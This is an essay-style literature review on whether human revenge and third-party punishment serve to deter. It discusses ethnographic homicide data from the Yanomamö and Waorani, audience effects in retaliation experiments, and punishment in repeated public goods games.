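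McCullough and colleagues suggest that courts displace private revenge. The deterrence account explains why they would, since courts do some of the deterring themselves and also discourage revenge by punishing the avenger. But revenge could also keep courts from being set up. *Revenge*, a political scientist's post on Broadstreet, a blog about political economy and history, describes a model in which people who rely on retaliation have less reason to set up courts, because courts would punish avengers along with offenders. In the model, societies without courts can also keep order by avoiding known cheats, so weak institutions would allow revenge but not require it.

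Counting acts of revenge can't show whether revenge deters, either. The sociologist Roger Gould searched court records from Corsica, which was famous for its vendettas, and found that acts of revenge were rare. People seldom have to carry out a threat that everyone believes. A low rate of revenge could therefore mean that deterrence is succeeding or that nobody bothers to retaliate, and a high rate could mean that people depend on revenge or that it keeps failing to deter.

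The same problem affects evidence from modern cities. In *Retaliatory Homicide* (2003), Kubrin and Weitzer studied 2,161 homicides in St. Louis between 1985 and 1995 and found that retaliatory killings were concentrated in poor neighborhoods and rare in affluent ones. They attribute the difference to disadvantage and to a local culture that developed in response to deprivation and problematic policing. This fits the idea that people avenge themselves when they can't rely on the police, but McCullough and colleagues acknowledge that violence in general may be more common in such places.

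Even a pattern specific to revenge would show where people retaliate, but not what they gain by it. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know whether residents who retaliated were attacked less often afterwards than similar residents who did not. Homicide is also a difficult case because death, rather than deterrence, stops the offender from offending again, so the killing can deter only his allies and other onlookers.

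### Do avengers leave more children?

The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon tried to connect revenge directly with reproduction. His *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) covers 23 years of research among the Yanomamö of Venezuela and Brazil. In the 12 villages he analyzed, 44 percent of the men aged 25 or older had taken part in a killing, and violence caused about 30 percent of deaths among adult men.

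The Yanomamö told Napoleon Chagnon that groups known for swift retaliation suffer fewer attacks. He describes a village of about 75 people whose headman was killed in a raid in 1965. For about a year, the demoralized villagers refused to retaliate and took refuge with neighboring groups. Their hosts seduced their women and took some by force, correctly predicting that the men would do nothing. The villagers regained their independence after they began a series of revenge raids, and ten years later they were still raiding the group that had killed their headman. This rare before-and-after comparison supports deterrence, but it concerns a single village that had just lost its leader.

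Chagnon also found that men who had killed had more wives and children than other men. The blog Singing to the Plants (2009) gives the difference as more than twice as many wives and three times as many children. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* recounts the anthropologist Brian Ferguson's objection that the killers were older and more often headmen, and such men have larger families anyway. A fair comparison has to allow for age. But if killing helps a man become headman, comparing only men of equal rank hides part of what he gained by killing. Chagnon's count of killers also covered only living men, so it left out those who had killed and then died young in someone else's revenge.

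Beckerman and colleagues (2009), in *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, found the opposite among the Waorani, who may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropology. They designed their study to avoid the objections to Chagnon's work, interviewing 121 elders and reconstructing the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors. The more aggressive warriors had lower reproductive success. Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the spacing of revenge raids may help explain the difference from Chagnon's result. A warrior needs some years of peace to benefit from his reputation, and he may not get them if the next raid comes too soon.

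Neither comparison isolates deterrence. Some killers in Chagnon's data were not avengers but had killed within their own group, mostly over sexual jealousy. Strong or well-connected men might both fight more and marry more, even if fighting brought them nothing. Yanomamö raiders usually shot the first man they met in the enemy village, whoever he was. If a village's reputation for revenge prevented such attacks, it protected the men who stayed at home as well as those who had killed. Comparing killers with non-killers in the same villages would miss that benefit and mostly measure private rewards such as status and wives.

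The Yanomami and the Waorani may also differ from the societies in which revenge evolved, though how much is uncertain. Ferguson (2015), in *History, Explanation, and War among the Yanomami*, rejects Chagnon's picture of a Stone Age people untouched by outside history. The Waorani at least show that revenge can continue on a ruinous scale without deterring enough further revenge to stop the cycle. According to Live Science's *Lessons from Earth's Most Murderous People*, other Waorani had killed almost half the population, only about 500 people were left, and avengers tried to wipe out their enemies completely.

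## Victims who retaliate in front of others

Victims in dos Santos and colleagues' donation game punished less when their punishment scores were hidden from donors, so they apparently retaliated partly because later donors would learn of it. Outside such games, an audience may also see the injury, have opinions about it, and step in. McCullough and colleagues cite three older studies that link onlookers, or their opinions, to more retaliation, and a fourth in which being observed did not make victims more likely to punish.

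### Looking weak

In an experiment by Brown (1968), a confederate systematically exploited adolescents in a bargaining game. An audience then told some of them that they had looked foolish and weak, and others that they had looked good. Johnson (1971) reports in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* that the humiliated players were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliating meant giving up winnings.

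Brown gave both groups an audience and varied what the onlookers thought of the victim. Deterrence can explain the result, since onlookers are more likely to attack a victim they think is weak. But shame would produce the same difference, and so would anger, since being called a fool by an audience is a second insult.

Johnson's own experiment was about defying a threat. Twenty male students each played a game in which two nations race across a map toward goals. The best goal was worth 3,000 points and the next best 1,000, and only one player could win each. The student's opponent secretly worked for Johnson and always went for the best goal. Once the student had moved toward that goal, the opponent sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. A student who ignored the note and won the race would be left with nothing if the opponent carried out the threat. He could have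 taken the 1,000 points unopposed instead. An attractive woman watched and plotted the moves on a wall map for half of the students, and a man did so for the other half.

| Observer | Obeyed at once | Defied at first, then obeyed | Never obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The men who played in front of the woman also thought their opponent was more foolish and less greedy, and they cared less about avoiding the fine. Johnson suggests that they had come to see the threat as a personal attack rather than a move in a contest for money.

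Defying a threat is not revenge, and each group had only ten men. Still, the woman was presumably no more likely than the man to exploit the student later, so a wish to impress her explains the difference, rather than a wish to deter the observer.

The experiment also suggests that audiences can make retaliation less effective. The offender may care about his image as much as the victim does, and a public challenge makes it harder for him to back down. Johnson notes that announcing a threat publicly may make it more credible, but recommends delivering threats in private. In terms of the earlier inequality, an audience adds observers to deter, but can also raise the risk of a counterattack and make the offender harder to deter. The deterrence account therefore doesn't imply that victims should always retaliate more in public.

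### Weak and powerful victims

Kim, Smith and Brigham (1998), in *Effects of power imbalance and the presence of third parties on reactions to harm*, varied whether a third party was present. At the start of each session, a confederate unjustly harmed a participant who had either more or less power than the confederate. With no third party, powerful victims took more revenge than weak ones, but in front of a third party who cared about justice, weak victims took more.

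The result without a third party makes sense if victims weigh the risk of a counterattack, which is smaller for the powerful. But that result may not hold generally. In *Effect of power to harm on retaliative aggression among males and females*, participants set electric shocks for each other during a reaction-time task, and those with less power to harm their opponent consistently chose stronger shocks than those with equal or greater power. Perhaps the weaker side has to use more force to be taken seriously.

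The reversal in front of a third party is harder to interpret, because the third party could have produced it either by emboldening weak victims or by restraining powerful ones who didn't want to look like bullies. McCullough and colleagues cite the study as evidence that victims retaliate more when they know the audience is aware that they were treated particularly unjustly, but the reversal itself shows only that the third party affected weak and powerful victims differently.

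An onlooker who cares about justice might also protect the victim. If a weak victim expects the onlooker to intervene when the offender hits back, revenge becomes less dangerous. The onlooker's presence would then encourage revenge even if the victim had no reason to deter the onlooker.

### Arguments between men

The third study took place outside the laboratory. Felson (1982), in *Impression management and the escalation of aggression and violence*, found that when two men argue on the street, the argument is twice as likely to turn violent if a third person is present.

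This is a large difference, but onlookers do not turn up at random. They are more common outside bars, where men are also more likely to be drunk. A third person may also be a friend of one of the men and join in. Violence is also a broader measure than revenge, because it includes cases where the man who gave offence struck first or where neither man was clearly the victim.

Felson and Steadman (1983), in *Situational Factors in Disputes Leading to Criminal Violence*, studied how violent disputes develop, using official data on 159 homicides and assaults that had led to imprisonment. The disputes tended to begin with an attack on someone's identity. Attempts to influence the other person failed, then came threats, and finally a physical attack. This sequence fits the idea that people fight to repair their standing. But all 159 disputes ended in violence, so they can't show what makes an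 argument more likely to turn violent.

Onlookers can also stop fights. The sociologist Randall Collins, quoted on the blog Isegoria, describes research using security-camera footage from English pubs and the streets outside, in which friends separated the fighters in the great majority of angry disputes. Collins adds that quarrels tend to lose energy when the audience ignores them. *Beyond the Dyad*, a thesis that combines camera footage with modelling, also found that group processes can escalate or inhibit violence. Felson's doubling may therefore be an average over onlookers with opposite effects.

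### When the experimenter can't see

McCullough and colleagues cite one contrary result, from Bolton and Zwick's (1995) study of anonymity in the ultimatum game. Bolton and Zwick found little support for the idea that responders reject low offers because the experimenter is watching and they don't want to look like pushovers. If that were the reason, responders should accept more low offers when the experimenter can't tell who did what.

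Later experiments mostly had similar results. Franzen and Pointner found no significant differences in rejection rates between the conditions of their ultimatum experiment, and concluded that emotions cause people to punish even under heightened anonymity. In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) varied only participants' anonymity from the experimenter in three of the most common economic games, and found no significant effect in any of them. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) also found no evidence that anonymity matters in the dictator game. These last two studies are only indirect evidence about retaliation, because the first examined prosocial behavior in general and the second examined gifts.

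These null results count less against deterrence than against the idea that victims retaliate harder whenever anyone is watching. The experimenter will never make the responder an offer, so the responder has nothing to gain by seeming tough in front of him. The mismatch hypothesis could explain the results by supposing that people never quite feel unobserved, even when they are. But if people respond so little to real changes in who can see them, they are not finely tuned to audiences.

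The experimenter's identity may matter even if being seen by the experimenter does not. Johnson cites a report by Deutsch (1969) that men had more trouble reaching a cooperative settlement when a woman ran the session than when a man did. As in Johnson's experiment, the men seem to have cared how they looked to a particular person.

Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) varied what proposers in an ultimatum game could learn, which matters more for deterrence. In one version, proposers did not find out whether responders had accepted or rejected their offers. Responders still rejected many offers, so a large part of their retaliation didn't depend on the proposer knowing about it. They rejected even more when proposers did find out.

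Abbink and colleagues conjecture that responders made the additional rejections to give themselves, as a group, a reputation for toughness. Proposers did learn from rejections what responders would put up with. But a purely selfish responder would leave the rejecting to others, because he alone would lose money by it and the benefit would go to whichever responder the proposer met next. Responders may also have found rejection more satisfying when the proposer knew about it, regardless of what he learned.

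### Which observers should matter

An audience could increase retaliation in at least four ways. The victim may want to deter the onlookers from exploiting him. He may feel ashamed and want to restore his status in their eyes. Being watched may arouse him and so strengthen an angry impulse. Or he may think that the onlookers approve of hitting back. These explanations differ on who has to be watching for retaliation to increase.

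| Explanation | Likely future attacker | Friend | Stranger he will never meet again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Large increase | Little effect, unless the friend spreads the news | No effect, unless the stranger spreads the news |
| Shame and status | Increase if the victim wants his respect | Large increase | Small increase |
| Arousal | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Perceived approval | Depends on his view of revenge | Depends on the friend's view, which may count for more | Depends on the stranger's view |

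The arousal explanation also predicts that an audience will have an effect even if it arrived after the offence and doesn't know what happened. The deterrence explanation predicts a much smaller effect, since these onlookers would learn little from the retaliation.

Shame could have evolved partly because it drove people to correct an impression of weakness that invited attack, so it is not always a rival explanation to deterrence. It becomes one when it depends on whose respect the victim wants rather than on who might harm him. Johnson's results tend to support this rival explanation, as do those of Archibald and Cohen (1971), who found that people in public belittled evaluators whose assessment of them clashed with their self-esteem. They interpret this as evidence that people seek approval. However, an unexpectedly low evaluation could also suggest that the evaluator will treat the person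 badly in future, so deterrence could explain the response too.

The desire for others' approval is hard to separate from a person's own convictions about retaliation. McCullough and colleagues describe a study by Brezina and colleagues (2004) that followed roughly 900 adolescent boys. Those who thought violence was an appropriate response to insults and violations of honor committed more violence over the next year, including gang fights and attacks meant to injure or kill. These boys may expect their friends to admire retaliation, but they might also retaliate with no friends around.

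*The value of vengefulness* (Benard, 2015) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of an audience of possible attackers. Participants played the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players compete for a prize and each chooses whether to fight or give way. If both fight, both suffer losses. Benard compared the chance to earn a reputation for answering aggression with the chance to earn one for starting it. Only the first made participants more aggressive. A reputation for answering aggression also deterred partners better and did more to convince others that the player was a strong competitor.

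Arousal does not easily explain this difference, since a player's conduct could become known in either case. Deterrence fits it well, but perceived approval predicts the same difference, since people may expect others to approve of hitting back more than of starting a fight. Players may also have worked out that retaliating would help them, because a reputation for answering aggression did benefit them. The effect of reputation also depended on how able a competitor the player was, as expected if people retaliate more readily when they are better able to fight.

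None of these experiments compared onlookers who could exploit the victim later with onlookers who could not, which would be the best test of deterrence. The theft game that Claessens and colleagues used could be adapted to do this. An observer would watch the theft and the victim's response, and could then steal either from that victim or only from someone else. The victim would know which before responding. Of the four explanations, only deterrence gives the victim more reason to punish when he could be the observer's next target.

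## Bystanders who punish when they are watched

Researchers have tested the effect of an audience more cleanly on bystanders than on victims. A bystander who punishes someone for cheating a stranger gives something up to hurt the offender, as a victim taking revenge does, although the bystander is not taking revenge himself. If he gives up more when other people will find out, being seen to punish probably benefits him, and it might benefit a victim in the same way.

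### How much bystanders will pay

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) ran the best-known experiments on third-party punishment. In one, a dictator had 100 points to share, and an observer could spend up to 50 points of his own to make the dictator lose three times as many. Fourteen of the 22 observers were willing to punish. When the dictator gave nothing, observers spent an average of 14 points, so the dictator lost 42 and finished with 58, still more than the 50 he would have kept by sharing equally.

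In a second experiment, observers watched a prisoner's dilemma. Eleven of 24 spent points to punish a player who defected on a cooperator, and the average spent across all 24 was only 3.35 points out of 40.

Fehr and Fischbacher also compared bystanders with victims. For every 10 points that a dictator kept beyond an equal share, victims took away about 14 points and bystanders about 6. Keeping more than an equal share was therefore profitable when only a bystander could punish it. The difference may depend on the experiment's design, since FeldmanHall and colleagues (2014) found that people punished more on behalf of others than for themselves.

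Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) point out in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* that the amount of third-party punishment also varies a good deal between experiments. In a 1986 study, 74 percent of participants gave up money to reduce the payment of someone who had divided a sum unfairly, but the same choice also rewarded someone who had been fair. When other researchers separated punishment from reward in 2002, only 15 percent punished the unfair player, and about as many punished fair ones.

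### Punishing in private and in public

Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien wanted to know how much bystanders would punish if nobody, including the experimenter, could find out. To create a real offence, they first had 14 students play a trust game in pairs one morning. The first player could end the game and split $20 with the second, or let the second player choose between $20 for each of them and a larger sum for himself. The larger sum varied across five versions of the game, and in the most extreme the second player could take $39 and leave his partner $1. Only one first player trusted his partner in that version, and the partner took the $39.

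That afternoon, 43 other students saw a copy of this pair's game sheet. Each received $7 and could spend any part of it to reduce the second player's payment by three times the amount spent. The instructions used the word "deduction" for this and never mentioned punishment. In the anonymous condition, students sealed their money in two envelopes and dropped the one for the deduction into a closed bin on their way out. In the other condition, students counted out the deduction in front of an experimenter.

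Nine of the 24 anonymous students punished (38 percent), as did nine of the 19 who had to face the experimenter (47 percent). Kurzban and colleagues don't report average spending for each condition, but the students' earnings imply an average of about $1.50 across both. The difference in spending between the conditions narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who faced the experimenter were more likely to spend over half their money, but Kurzban and colleagues added this comparison after the first test fell short, so the experiment is only suggestive.

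The second experiment was larger and used a clearer offence. The players in a prisoner's dilemma moved one after the other, and the game sheet labeled their choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". Kurzban and colleagues selected a game in which the first player cooperated and the second defected, so the defector received $30 and his partner nothing. If both had cooperated, each would have received $25. A new group of 87 students then each had $10 to spend on deductions. In a third condition, each student had to stand up at the end and announce the decision to a room of about 15 participants and two experimenters.

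| Who would know | Share who punished | Average spent | Average loss to the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 | $3.18 |
| The experimenter | 65% | $2.54 | $7.62 |
| Experimenters and other participants | 67% | $3.17 | $9.51 |

Both observed groups spent significantly more than the anonymous group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With a single witness, average spending on punishment more than doubled. The defector had gained $5 by defecting, so the anonymous punishments would have left him better off than if he had cooperated, and the observed ones would have left him worse off.

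The students' written comments are consistent with these results. One in the anonymous condition saw "no reason not to take as much money as I could" but thought it right to deduct a little. In the public condition, at least one student lied when announcing the outcome. None of the observed students wrote that they had punished because people were watching. Independent raters found their comments slightly angrier and less selfish than those of the anonymous students, so being watched may make people angrier. The observed students may also have been unwilling to admit that they cared how they looked.

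Piazza and Bering (2008) likewise found that punishment is sensitive to an audience.

The effect of the experimenter is surprising because Bolton and Zwick found little sign of one among victims in the ultimatum game. Kurzban and colleagues suggest that the desire to punish someone who has cheated you is strong enough to outweigh the desire for money, with or without witnesses, whereas the desire to punish on a stranger's behalf is weak and depends on being watched. If so, the first desire might come from repeated dealings with particular people and the second from the benefits of a good reputation.

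This comparison is between separate experiments that differed in more than who was harmed. In Bolton and Zwick's game, a responder could give up 60 cents to cost the proposer $3.40, or nearly $6 for each dollar spent. Kurzban's bystanders could take away only $3 for each dollar they spent. Victims may have cared less about being seen partly because punishing was cheaper for them. A fair test would put victims and bystanders in the same game, with punishment at the same price, and vary only who finds out.

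### Punishment as a sign of trustworthiness

A bystander might want the experimenter to see him punish even though the experimenter will never have a chance to cheat him. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) propose in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that people can show they are not selfish by punishing selfishness in others.

For this to work, the harm people incur by punishing, minus any benefits, must be smaller for trustworthy people than for exploitative ones. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why it would be. A victim or a community leader may reward someone who prevents harm to others, and such rewards should be worth more to people who already benefit from being honest. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them if the offender retaliates.

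Suppose that half of a group of 100 people are trustworthy. Anyone who picks a trustworthy partner gains $2, and anyone who picks an exploitative one loses $4, so picking at random loses $1 on average. Suppose also that punishing costs less than a partnership is worth for 40 percent of the trustworthy people but for only 10 percent of the exploitative ones, and that these are the people who punish. The punishers are then 20 trustworthy people and 5 exploitative ones. Picking a partner from among them gains 80 cents on average, while picking from the other 75 people loses $1.60. It therefore makes sense to accept only punishers as partners, and this makes punishing worthwhile for those who can do it cheaply. (The dollar amounts are invented, but the proportions match one of the cases that Jordan and colleagues simulated.)

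If people have a better way to show they are trustworthy, punishment should lose much of its value as a signal. Giving something up to help someone is more informative, because it resembles what a trustworthy partner will later have to do. Someone who could have helped but only punished may even make a bad impression.

Jordan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with about 1,200 pairs of people. In the first stage, one member of each pair played a game with other players. He could punish someone who had refused to share money, decide whether to share money himself, or do both in separate rounds. In the second stage, the pair played a trust game. His partner, the investor, learned what he had done and then decided how much money to send him.

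When punishing was the only possible signal, partners sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 8 percentage points more. When people could also help, the share who punished fell from 41 to 30 percent. Partners then sent punishers only 4 points more, and punishers returned no more than anyone else. Partners sent helpers 37 to 39 points more than non-helpers, whether or not people could also punish.

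These results may also explain a conflict in earlier research. In an experiment that gave participants no information about helping, Nelissen (2008) found that they placed much more trust in punishers. Barclay (2006) found little such effect when participants could see who had helped.

A reputation for trustworthiness attracts partners, while a reputation for retaliating keeps exploiters away. In Jordan's trust game, the recipient could not retaliate if his partner sent little, so fear of him was not a sensible reason to send more. In a further experiment, Jordan and colleagues replaced the trust game with an ultimatum game for some pairs, which let a punisher reject a low offer. Partners who thought him vengeful should then have offered him more. Partners did offer punishers more, but only by 3 percentage points, compared with 16 in the trust game. People seem to infer from third-party punishment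 mainly that the punisher will treat them fairly, and only to a small extent that he will retaliate if they treat him badly.

Jordan and colleagues don't claim that punishers plan any of this. Moral outrage may be the immediate motive, and habits formed in public may carry over to times when nobody is watching.

### Punishing when the case is unclear

If people punish partly to impress others, they might punish offenders whose guilt they have not examined. Jordan and Kteily (2023) asked Americans whether they would sign punitive petitions on politically divisive subjects. Participants could first read articles that argued against the petition. More people signed when a member of their own party would see whether they had, and some of those who signed had not read the articles. But observers preferred punishers who had read them. When observers could also see who had read the articles, participants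 read them more often.

*Punitive but discerning*, a later paper in the same line of research, examines offences that are open to doubt. In one set of studies, Democrats and Republicans read about people who took part in punishing someone and predicted how this would affect the punishers' reputations. They expected punishers to look better when the case was clear than when it was ambiguous. Even in ambiguous cases, they expected some benefit on average, and a larger one if the observers were strongly ideological. Some participants expected punishment to look good even though they thought it morally questionable.

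Other participants read a news article, which for Democrats covered allegations against a biologist and for Republicans covered a dean who might have discriminated against men. Each participant could then donate 30 cents to a group trying to hold the person accountable. Afterwards, another player decided how much of a dollar to share with the participant. In the public version, that player first learned whether the participant had donated. Publicity could increase support for punishment even when the case was ambiguous, but it did not make people less sensitive to the details.

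The other player could keep the whole dollar without any risk of retaliation, so participants had no reason to seem threatening. Their best hope of getting a share was to be liked. Concern for reputation can therefore lead people to punish more than they think the offender deserves, even when they are not trying to deter attacks on themselves.

### Punishment as self-protection

Krasnow and colleagues proposed that third-party punishment grew out of the risk of being the offender's next victim. To test this, they measured dictators' welfare tradeoff ratios toward other players by having them choose repeatedly between money for themselves and a fixed sum for another player. A dictator who would give up $10 but not $12 so that the other player could have $20 has a ratio of about 0.55.

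In the first study, with 119 participants, dictators who gave less to the recipient also placed a lower value on the bystander (a correlation of 0.43). A bystander could therefore learn something about how much the dictator valued him by watching how the dictator treated someone else. Participants guessed that the dictator valued them about as much as he valued the recipient, and the less they thought he valued them, the more they punished him. But because their guesses about themselves and the recipient were so similar, the study can't show whether they punished out of concern for themselves or for the recipient.

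The second study separated the two. Dictators had a dollar to divide with each of several people, and gave each person either 10 or 50 cents. Some punishers learned only how the dictator had treated one or two strangers, while others learned how he had treated both them and a stranger. In the latter group, the punisher's own treatment explained 19 percent of the variation in punishment. The stranger's treatment explained less than 3 percent, and its effect was not statistically significant.

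Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people who know how an offender treats them ignore how he treats others. That is too strong, because the study could have missed a small effect. People who had received 10 cents were also victims, and any theory would predict that victims punish. People who received a fair share and saw a stranger get 10 cents are a better test. If punishment exists to uphold the group's rules, they should still have punished, and they mostly didn't. But the dictator may also have earned some goodwill by treating them fairly. Punishers who knew only how he had treated two strangers spent more on punishment mainly when he had shortchanged both.

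Krasnow and colleagues also use this case to argue against the signaling explanation. People who want to look fair should punish even when they have been treated well themselves, because that would be an especially convincing display of fairness. However, the players were anonymous and had nobody to impress, so the objection applies to private punishment. Kurzban's and Jordan's strongest results concern punishment that others can see. Self-protection could explain why people spend small amounts on punishment in private, and reputation could explain why they spend more in public.

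### Bystanders who do nothing

Other researchers doubt that bystanders punish much in private. In most of these games, the experimenter gives a bystander some money, shows him an offence, and lets him do only two things, punish or keep the money, so many participants may conclude that they are supposed to punish.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) designed an experiment to avoid this and similar problems. Victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. The witnesses felt more envy of the unfair person's gain than anger at his behaviour. A second experiment suggested that people who only imagine an unfair act are bad at predicting how they would feel about it. Many punishment games ask bystanders to commit in advance to a response for each possible offence, so the results may reflect anger that people wrongly expect to feel.

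That explanation can account for only part of the evidence. Krasnow and colleagues cite work by Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), who found that bystanders behave much the same whether they commit in advance or respond to an actual offence. Kurzban's students also responded to a real defection, and 42 percent of them paid to punish it anonymously. Pressure to do something with the money may still be one reason they punished.

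Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) then ran five experiments with insults instead of unfair divisions of money, and gave participants as little reason as possible to think they ought to punish. People insulted by a stranger became angry and punished him. People who saw him insult another stranger felt some anger but did not punish him, except in one experiment, where they may have been trying to avoid the disapproval of other bystanders.

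If these results are right, third-party punishment of strangers depends heavily on social pressure. That would help explain Kurzban's audience effect, but it would also make the effect a poor guide to revenge. Victims punished in the same experiments where bystanders did nothing, so they evidently have a motive that doesn't need an audience.

### From bystanders to victims

Jordan's signal of trustworthiness works because untrustworthy people are less likely to pay to punish on a stranger's behalf. A victim's retaliation reveals less about whether he can be trusted, because honest and dishonest people alike get angry when someone cheats them. It tells observers more about what happens to people who cheat him. The deterrence account of revenge depends on this reputation for retaliating, and Jordan's ultimatum experiment suggests that bystanders gain little of it by punishing. A large audience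 effect among bystanders is therefore weak evidence that victims retaliate to deter the people watching.

Krasnow's results bear more directly on revenge because they concern how people interpret an offence rather than how they want to appear to others. They support the idea that how much people punish depends on what an offence reveals about the offender's regard for them. Victims have much better evidence of that regard than bystanders do, which would help explain why victims punish more.

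In the experiments with insults, people punished a stranger who had insulted them, punished him less if he had insulted their friend, and did not punish him if he had insulted another stranger. Retaliating for a friend counts as revenge, since the friend is an ally. Pure retribution doesn't predict this decline in punishment, because the insult was no less wrong when its target was a stranger, but deterrence does, because people have more to lose from future attacks on their friends than from attacks on strangers. Affection would have the same effect, however, and separating it from deterrence would require comparing friends whom the participant likes equally but depends on to different degrees.

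## Retaliation when the parties expect to meet again

A victim who expects to meet the offender again can prevent more harm by retaliating, but also has more to lose. Researchers have mostly studied this trade-off in public goods games, by keeping groups together or adding rounds. Each change raises both the benefits and the risks of punishing, so these experiments can show which effect is larger in a particular game, but not the size of each.

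### Fixed and changing groups

The best-known comparison of punishment in lasting and changing groups is *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999). Its 112 players were in groups of four. Forty stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, and 72 joined a new random group every round. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token a player contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each group member. In the version with punishment, players could then assign each other points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

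| | Fixed groups | Changing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Extra punishment points for each token below the others' average | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Punishments of players who gave less than 20 tokens | 125 | 368 |
| How often the punished player gave more in the next round | 89% | 78% |

Punishment rose more steeply with the size of the offence in fixed groups than in changing groups. But it was also rarer in fixed groups, where members gave each other less cause to punish. Fixed groups had roughly 31 punishments per 100 contribution decisions, and changing groups had roughly 51.

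The steeper response fits deterrence. After a punishment in a fixed group, free-riders who gave more raised their contributions by about 4.6 tokens. The punisher's share of that increase was 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84 tokens in the next round alone, which nearly covers the price of two punishment points. In changing groups, the increase was 3.8 tokens, and the punisher had only a 13 percent chance of being in the free-rider's next group. His expected share was therefore about 0.2 tokens. (Some free-riders would probably have given more anyway, so both figures are likely to be too high.)

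Fixed groups also gained more than changing groups from having the option to punish. In the first round, both kinds of group earned about 40 percent less with the option than without it. Fixed groups were earning more with it by the fourth round, but changing groups took until the ninth.

However, members of fixed groups also settled on a common standard, with 57 percent of contributions falling within two tokens of the others' average, compared with 26 percent in changing groups. Free-riding is a clearer breach when everyone else gives the same amount, so players may have punished it more harshly for that reason, whatever they expected to gain later.

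When groups changed at random, players still punished each missing token more than half as heavily as they did in fixed groups. Two further sessions cut the chance of meeting the same person again from 13 percent in the randomly changing groups to zero, with no clear change in how heavily players punished low contributors. The prospect of meeting again seems to strengthen a tendency to punish that people have even without it.

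### Longer games

*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which Gächter, Renner and Sefton put 207 people in fixed groups of three and told them in advance whether they would play a game for 10 rounds or 50. In some groups, players could punish each other by spending 1 token for every 3 they removed.

In the 10-round game, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens per round. In the 50-round game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. Groups need time to recover what they lose to early punishment, so short experiments can make punishment look more wasteful than it is in a lasting group.

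In the first ten rounds, people who knew they had 50 rounds already contributed more and imposed smaller punishments than people in the shorter game. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter explains that free-riders in the long game know there are punishers, so "punishment just works as a threat" and people rarely need to use it. Players may also have been more lenient toward people they would be dealing with for longer. The size of the punishments alone can't distinguish these explanations, because people who contribute more also give others less to punish. Detecting leniency would require comparing responses to equally large offences.

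McCullough and colleagues list several conditions that make punishment especially good at raising contributions, including many repeated interactions, a low price for punishing, and the freedom to choose partners by their past contributions. But longer relationships do not always make punishment worthwhile. In Nikiforakis's experiment, when players could retaliate against those who punished them, cooperation broke down even in groups that stayed together. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when players have more ways to punish.

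Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) also point out that punishing someone in a typical public goods experiment doesn't reduce what he can contribute in the next round, but outside the laboratory it might. If a band of hunters punishes a man for shirking in a battle, he and his punishers will have less energy for the next day's hunt, so they may catch less, eat less and become weaker still. A victim who depends on the offender's work can therefore lose by punishing him even if the offender bears no grudge.

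In the largest experiment on these questions, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game across 360 versions, with 7,100 participants. Depending on the version, punishment improved welfare by as much as 43 percent or reduced it by as much as 44 percent. Longer games made punishment more effective to a degree that depended on whether the players could communicate, so the result from the 50-round game may not hold for long relationships in general.

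### The last round

In the last round of a game, punishment can't improve anyone's later behavior. If players punished only for that purpose, they wouldn't punish in the last round, and free-riders who foresaw this would stop contributing.

Everyone in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups knew the game would end after ten rounds. Yet with punishment available, 82.5 percent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round, and everyone contributed something. When the same people played without punishment, 53 percent contributed nothing in the last round. Players apparently expected others to punish free-riding right up to the end. Because there was little free-riding left to punish, this is better evidence of what players expected than of what punishers would have done. But in the sessions where nobody met twice, players did punish in the final round.

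Yong reports that average earnings fell sharply in the last round of the 50-round game, as people tried to free-ride or punished "with impunity". Someone who punishes in the last round deters nobody but need not fear retaliation. If punishment did rise then, the prospect of future rounds may have been restraining people from punishing as well as giving them a reason to do it. The fall in earnings is weak evidence that punishment rose, because free-riding would also have lowered earnings.

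Last-round punishment is evidence against the idea that people calculate what each punishment will gain them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that anger evolved to deter, because anger that ignores consequences can deter better than calculation. But the players knew exactly when the game would end, so a finely tuned desire to punish should have weakened at least somewhat in the last round.

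### Punishing a partner and then cooperating with him

Krasnow and colleagues predicted that people punish the partners they intend to keep dealing with afterward. In their 2012 experiments, 93 students in one study and 119 in another played two-round trust games with partners that were secretly computer programs.

In the first study, a student could take a safe $1.20 or trust his partner. If he trusted, he got $1.50 when the partner cooperated and 90 cents when the partner cheated. A cheated student could then pay 30 cents to reduce the partner's earnings by $1.20, which left them both with 60 cents. In the second round, the partner always trusted the student, who could cooperate or cheat.

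Students punished 47 percent of cheats in the first study and 64 percent in the second, which used slightly different payoffs. The odds that a student would later cooperate with a cheat were 11 to 13 times higher if the student had punished the cheat. Students were about as likely to cooperate with a cheat they had punished as with a partner who had never cheated them. Whether they punished a partner did not depend on how that partner had treated other people.

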